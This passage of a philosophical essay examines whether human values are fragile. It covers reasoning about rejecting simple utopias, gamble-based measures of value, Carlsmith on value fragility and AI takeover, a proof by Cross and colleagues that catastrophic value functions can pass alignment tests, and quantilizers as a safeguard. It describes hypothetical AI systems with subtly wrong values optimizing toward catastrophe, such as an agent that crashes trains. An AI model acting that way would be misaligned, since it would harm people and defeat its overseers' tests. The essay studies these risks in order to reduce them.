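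The table's last two rows differ only in whether errors in our reactions to the three cases are independent. Hedonium, the endless replay and the imaginary discoveries are all strange worlds described briefly from the outside, so a general dislike of such descriptions could cause us to reject all three. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this dislike makes a person reject everything. Otherwise, she rejects each world independently, with probability 0.8 if her values are complex and 0.2 if they are simple. Her overall probability of rejecting any one world is still 0.9 if her values are complex and 0.6 if they are simple. The chance that she rejects all three is then 75.6% if her values are complex and 50.4% if they are simple. This gives the same 60% probability of complex values as a single rejection, so the second and third rejections add no evidence.

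If we could rule out the general dislike, the same three rejections would raise the chance that her values are complex to more than 98%. Finding out whether people dislike all such descriptions would therefore be more useful than inventing more worlds for them to reject. Asking more people wouldn't solve the problem either, since they could all share the same bias.

Writers also chose these worlds to repel readers, and we seldom hear about the ones that failed to. Suppose a writer privately tries five independent cases with the original probabilities and publishes one that people reject. The chance of finding at least one is over 99.9% if values are complex and about 99% if they are simple. A reader who thought it 50% likely that values are complex, and who learns only that the writer found such a case, should now think it barely more than 50% likely.

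This is less damaging to the hedonium example than to the other worlds, because a hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible has to accept whatever world contains the most. But a critic still chooses how to fill in the details. Nobody knows whether the most efficient blissful mind would be a twitching speck or have a rich inner life, and a writer who wants readers to reject hedonism has an obvious reason to describe the speck.

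## Whether losing one value would leave a future worthless

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky predicts that any future shaped without detailed human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". Carlsmith also quotes him as saying that if you had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting world would fall off rapidly. But losing one of the many things people value might be anything from a disappointment to a disaster.

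Someone who rejects a universe of endlessly replayed bliss could mean any of these:

- It is worse than the best universe we could have.
- It is far worse than the best, but still worth a great deal.
- It is worth almost nothing, so an empty universe would be hardly any worse.

The argument from simple utopias holds under any of these verdicts, but the full fragility thesis requires the last one. If the best universe scores 100 and an empty one scores 0, the three verdicts might correspond to scores of 90, 5 and 0.001. A person who gives the replayed universe a 5 agrees that a machine with no concept of boredom would lose 95% of the future's possible value, but she would still choose that universe over an empty one. If the best future spans billions of galaxies, 5% of its value could be far more than the value of everything that has happened on Earth so far.

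### A gamble that measures the loss

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define quantities of value in a way that can separate these verdicts. They set extinction at 0 and the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve at 1, and they place every other future on this scale by comparing it with gambles. A gamble that produces the best future with probability p, and extinction otherwise, is worth

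p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If you would prefer a 1% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of hedonium, you value hedonium at less than 1% of the best future. If you would rather have the hedonium, you value it at more than 1%. Someone who would give up hedonium for a one-in-a-million chance of the best future thinks hedonium is almost worthless, while someone who would refuse any chance below one in twenty thinks it is far worse than the best future but still valuable.

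The deaths of people now alive could affect the answer, so suppose they will all live long and happy lives whatever you choose, and your choice only determines what comes afterwards.

Dislike of risk is harder to remove. On this definition, anyone who hates gambling with the whole future gives every safe option a higher value, so two people could find hedonium equally bleak and still give different answers. Asking them about another safe option too would help. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They compare a guarantee of this with a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Someone who refuses both that gamble and a similar one to escape hedonium may just dislike long odds.

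Doubt about your own values also raises the figure. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that hedonists are right and hedonium is the best possible future, and a 90% chance that it is worthless. If you average the two, hedonium is worth 0.1, and you should prefer it to the 1% gamble even though you think it is probably worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that averaging this way requires assuming that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same under both theories, which they consider arbitrary. To measure what you value, you should answer as if your own view were correct.

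Some people will find certain futures impossible to compare, so the method can't produce a number for them. For everyone else, it is more informative than asking whether they reject hedonium.

### Adding and multiplying

How much a future loses when it lacks one value depends on how values combine. Suppose a future has ten features that matter, and each gets a score between 0 and 1.

| Rule | All ten features at 0.9 | Nine features at 1 and one at 0 |
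|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Multiply the scores | 0.35 | 0 |

If we multiply, even a shortfall of a tenth in every feature costs almost two-thirds of the total.

To model why a single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest multiplying the scores of its features. In their simplest version, each score is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With five features, a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, or 7% as much. If we averaged the five scores instead, those percentiles would be about 0.87 and 0.59, so the second future would be about two-thirds as good as the first.

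They compare this with a person whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. They say such a person's well-being might be much closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives. This is plausible, but few people would conclude that the life is worthless. The example supports the claim that one flaw can remove much of the value, but it is much weaker evidence that one flaw can remove all of it.

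Different values might also combine in different ways. Consciousness is a good candidate for a value that multiplies the others, since many people think art and discovery would be worth nothing in a universe where nobody experienced anything. It is less clear that variety works this way, because the first time a mind has the best experience seems as valuable as it would be in any other universe, and only the value of the repetitions is in doubt.

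Under the square-root rule for valuing kinds of experience, a universe that puts 10²⁰ units of resources into one kind of experience scores 10¹⁰, while one that spreads them over 10²⁰ different kinds scores 10²⁰. The repetitive universe is almost worthless compared with the best one, with only one ten-billionth of its value. But it is still worth as much as ten billion different experiences of one unit each, which makes it extremely valuable compared with an empty universe. The rule fits on one line, so values can also be fragile without being complex.

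Another possible rule gives pleasure some value by itself and more in good company:

V = 0.1 × pleasure + 0.9 × (pleasure × variety × contact with reality)

Hedonium, with pleasure at 1 and the other values at 0, scores 0.1. Someone with these values would firmly reject it and say that most of what matters was missing, but she would still choose it over a 9% chance of the best future. Her rejection would sound just like that of someone who multiplied the values instead of adding them.

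It also matters whether we multiply within each part of the universe or across the whole. Suppose half the galaxies become hedonium and the other half contain varied civilizations. If we multiply within each galaxy, then add up the galaxies, the hedonium doesn't reduce the value of the other half, so the universe keeps at least half its value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) treats trade and compromise between people with different moral views as the most likely way to reach a mostly great future if only a narrow range of futures qualifies. Dividing up the galaxies is an obvious compromise, but it works only if value adds up across them.

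### How a pleasant future could fall far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that common-sense utopia, which sounds close to the best we could hope for, could lack most of the value of the best feasible future. In this utopia, people can choose among many cultures, science keeps advancing, wars have ended, and animals hardly suffer. But it might be far too small, treat conscious digital beings as property, or permit too much suffering in the name of freedom, and its happy inhabitants might never notice these flaws.

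A future society might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. If knowledge and friendship are good in themselves, that future might lose almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, then a future of rich human lives wastes resources that could have supported happiness machines. People who hold either view could therefore regard the other's utopia as nearly worthless.

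They then ask how many plausible moral views count a wide range of futures as "mostly great", meaning that those futures have at least half the value of the best feasible one. They call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that very few of the futures we might get without deliberately aiming for the best are mostly great. They find that most views are fussy, though for different reasons.

If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly great future has to use most of the resources we could ever reach. We could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. A mostly great future also has to use those resources in nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than almost all others, partly because experiences seem to vary so much. In one survey, more than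 half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

Suppose instead that value has a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilizations, humanity moves the total only a tiny distance along the curve of value against resources. The curve is almost straight over such a short distance, so the value humanity adds is again nearly proportional to the resources it uses.

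The ceiling could instead apply only to what humanity adds. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and common-sense utopia, which occupies one solar system, scores 0.5. If bad things count as much as good ones but have a separate limit, one solar system's worth of misery subtracts 0.5. A civilization spread across all the reachable stars could then score almost 1 for its good things and still lose 0.5 for misery around a minute fraction of those stars.

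A moral view is easier to satisfy if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling on value. But then a million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad would cancel out, and adding one common-sense utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this very hard to believe.

Their argument is good evidence that many pleasant futures would fall far short of the best. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion, because a future can fail to be mostly great and still be worth 40% of the best. They admit that their conclusion also conflicts with intuition, since it seems bizarre to prefer a slim chance of the best future to a guarantee of an extraordinarily good one. Anyone who sets that intuition aside on theoretical grounds should explain why our intuitions about hedonium are more reliable.

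Also, we could still reach a good future even if only a narrow range of futures is good. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for them. MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5% to 10%.

### Why slightly different values might diverge

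Yudkowsky's cases involve someone who optimizes the universe for values that are nearly right. The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for fragility applies to such cases. Two sets of values that agree about the options we normally face may disagree in the far larger space of options that a powerful optimizer searches. If they do, learning that a world scores highest on the slightly wrong values tells us nothing about how it scores on the right ones. We should then expect that world to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little.

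For example, someone who thinks only pleasure makes a life good and someone who thinks only satisfied desires do will both recommend good health. Forethought suggests that with enough technology, the life with the most pleasure might be one of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires to satisfy. Changes that improve a life on one view could then make it worse on the other.

Carlsmith asks, though, why the argument shouldn't also apply between humans, since nothing in it restricts it to machines. Some of his friends endorse the endless replay that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Even committed hedonists might disagree about exactly which pleasure is best, with one group wanting "hedonium-1" and another "hedonium-2". If small differences are enough to destroy almost all value, each group should see the other's ideal future as no better than a universe of paperclips. And if reading a book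 or falling in love slightly changed your values, you might have to say the same about the future you would then consider ideal.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans, even with complete control of the future, would make it much better than one full of paperclips. People might come to share the same values on reflection, or their more selfish desires might become easy to satisfy, but he regards both as empirical claims that need defending. If the second helps with humans, he adds, perhaps we could also build machines whose desires are easy to satisfy.

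You can also apply the gamble to the best future by the standards of a kind and thoughtful friend who disagrees with you about ethics. If you would choose that future over a 1% chance of your own ideal and a 99% chance of extinction, you don't believe that every small difference in values destroys almost all of a future's value, though you could still believe that some do.

*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) separates several claims that people tend to conflate. One is that agents who start with slightly different psychologies will still have different values after they reflect. Another is that when values differ slightly after reflection, a future optimized for one set will be nearly worthless by the other set's standards. Either could be true without the other, but the argument that people's ideal futures would diverge badly needs both.

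The argument also requires somebody to optimize very hard. Paperclips and human flourishing are so different that even a mild effort to make paperclips produces little that we value. But if an AI tries to be helpful and honest and has a slightly odd idea of honesty, Carlsmith thinks it is much less clear how hard it would have to optimize before its behavior diverged badly from what we wanted. He also questions whether every advanced agent would want ever more resources, or even have goals that it tries to maximize.

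Sharing power among many agents may not solve the problem. If one machine wants paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, they might divide the universe and fill it with all three. Carlsmith suspects that a balance of power could help in some other way, but he has not found a strong argument for it.

### What Cross and colleagues proved

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study the problem mathematically in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They suppose that researchers test whether an agent's value function is close enough to the human one, and then let the agent optimize the world. They call a value function "catastrophic" if optimizing for it more and more strongly drives human value down to the lowest level of any available state.

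They begin with a world that has finitely many states, each with a value from 0 to 1. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which makes two trains crash. The agent agrees about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, so it will crash the trains even though it is right about three-quarters of the states.

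If people value some states more than others but consider none perfect, a catastrophic value function can pass the test whenever the test tolerates an error about even one state. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so a function could be right about all but one of them and still be catastrophic.

The requirement is less strict when people regard some states as perfect and assign at least three different values overall. A catastrophic function must then be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. For example, if 20,000 of a million states are perfect, a test that guarantees an error rate of 2% or less rules out complete catastrophe.

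Cross and colleagues prove that in a world that varies continuously, a catastrophic value function can pass any such test, however rarely the test allows the agent's values to differ noticeably from ours. Their proof adds a spike to the human value function at the worst state, which makes that state the agent's favorite. The spike can be so thin that a random sample of states will almost certainly miss it.

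This result concerns errors that are rare but large. Errors that are small everywhere do much less damage. Let V be our values, V′ the agent's, and e the largest difference between them in any world. If w* is the best world by our values and w′ the best by the agent's, then

V(w′) ≥ V′(w′) − e ≥ V′(w*) − e ≥ V(w*) − 2e

An agent that misjudges the value of any world by at most 0.05 will choose a world within 0.1 of the best. So whether nearly correct values are safe depends on what "nearly" means.

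Leaving variety out of an agent's values probably causes the dangerous kind of error. Ordinary worlds contain plenty of variety, so the agent will judge them accurately, but it will make its worst mistakes about the worlds it ranks highest, which are tiled with copies of one thing. Leaving out a love of music might cause only small errors, since a world full of friendship, discovery and other kinds of beauty would still be very good without it.

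Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) did the earlier work closest to this question, treating human value as a combination of attributes. Cross and colleagues report that the pair found conditions under which every value function that omits one attribute is catastrophic. An optimizer has no reason to devote resources to an attribute it doesn't count, and if attributes compete for resources, that attribute will decline.

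Cross and colleagues add that it isn't enough for an agent's values to include every attribute people care about. Suppose people value a world at 2a + b, where a and b are the amounts of two goods, and the agent values it at a + 2b. With ten units to divide between the goods, people would put them all into a and score 20. The agent puts them all into b, which is worth 10 to people, half of what they could have had. If people instead valued the world at a times b, the agent's choice would be worth nothing to them.

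When the range of outcomes is bounded, the agent can end up at any outcome where getting more of one good means giving up some of another. The result can therefore be as bad as the worst of those outcomes. A complete catastrophe requires a range of outcomes that Cross and colleagues consider rather unnatural.

None of these proofs relies on intuitions about simple utopias. They assume that people have a value function without specifying its content, so they provide no evidence that our values are complex. The theorem about spikes applies to a hedonist's values as much as to Yudkowsky's, as long as they meet its mathematical conditions. It establishes only that catastrophic functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say their spiked function isn't especially natural, and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

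### When machines learn values from data

A programmer listing human values by hand can easily forget one, such as boredom, but a machine that learns from a vast amount of human writing seems less likely to miss it altogether. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this had already changed the problem. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model released that year, could answer ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett thought it could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person. He argued that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, who had described specifying human values as a hard problem, should now consider it easier. He concluded that the complexity of value implies little more than that machines have to learn our values instead of receiving a hand-written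 list.

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. Yudkowsky replied that he had been worried all along about whether a machine would care. A machine can use complicated information about our values to predict what we will say without wanting what we want. In his view, complexity matters because nobody has a reliable way to give a machine particular preferences, and an unreliable method is more dangerous when there is a lot to get right.

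His colleague Nate Soares raised a different objection. He said the hard part was identifying what would still be good under very strong optimization, and that a person's answers to ethical dilemmas reveal little about this. Barnett replied that if ordinary people could identify such things, GPT-4 nearly could too, and asked what models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to invent anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He also said learning values might not be very hard if a machine could be directed toward whatever careful humans would conclude.

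Barnett was right about complexity, since a model trained on enough philosophy will probably predict correctly that many people reject hedonium. But Soares's objection is about fragility, and good answers to familiar questions don't address it. A model's judgments could match ours in every case anyone has described and still be badly wrong about a world that only a powerful optimizer would find.

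*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a forum post about the results of Cross and colleagues, applies the same concern to recent AI systems. Developers align many of these systems only once, before deployment, for example by training them on people's ratings of their answers. If the ratings miss a rare but serious error, no later step is designed to correct it.

We don't know how likely such errors are. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that machine learning tends to favor simple functions. That might make an isolated spike unlikely, because describing it takes extra information. But a value function that ignores variety may be simpler than one that includes it, so the same tendency could make omissions more likely. Cross and colleagues also point out that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody knows which language corresponds to a given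 training process.

Developers could also limit the damage that wrong values do. Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticizes a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. It is part of a series in which he proposes controlling AI systems' motivations and options well enough to use their labor. A system with limited options can't fill the universe with anything, so its values may not have to be exactly right.

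Cross and colleagues favor designs that optimize less strongly, such as quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from its top-rated actions, say the top 1%, instead of always taking the highest-rated one. Suppose there are a million possible actions, and the machine is wrong about only one, the worst, which it rates as the best. A machine that always takes its top-rated action will choose the disaster, while a quantilizer picks from 10,000 actions and so has a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it. But if the machine ignored variety altogether, most of its top 1% might be different ways of tiling the universe, and picking among them at random would help much less.
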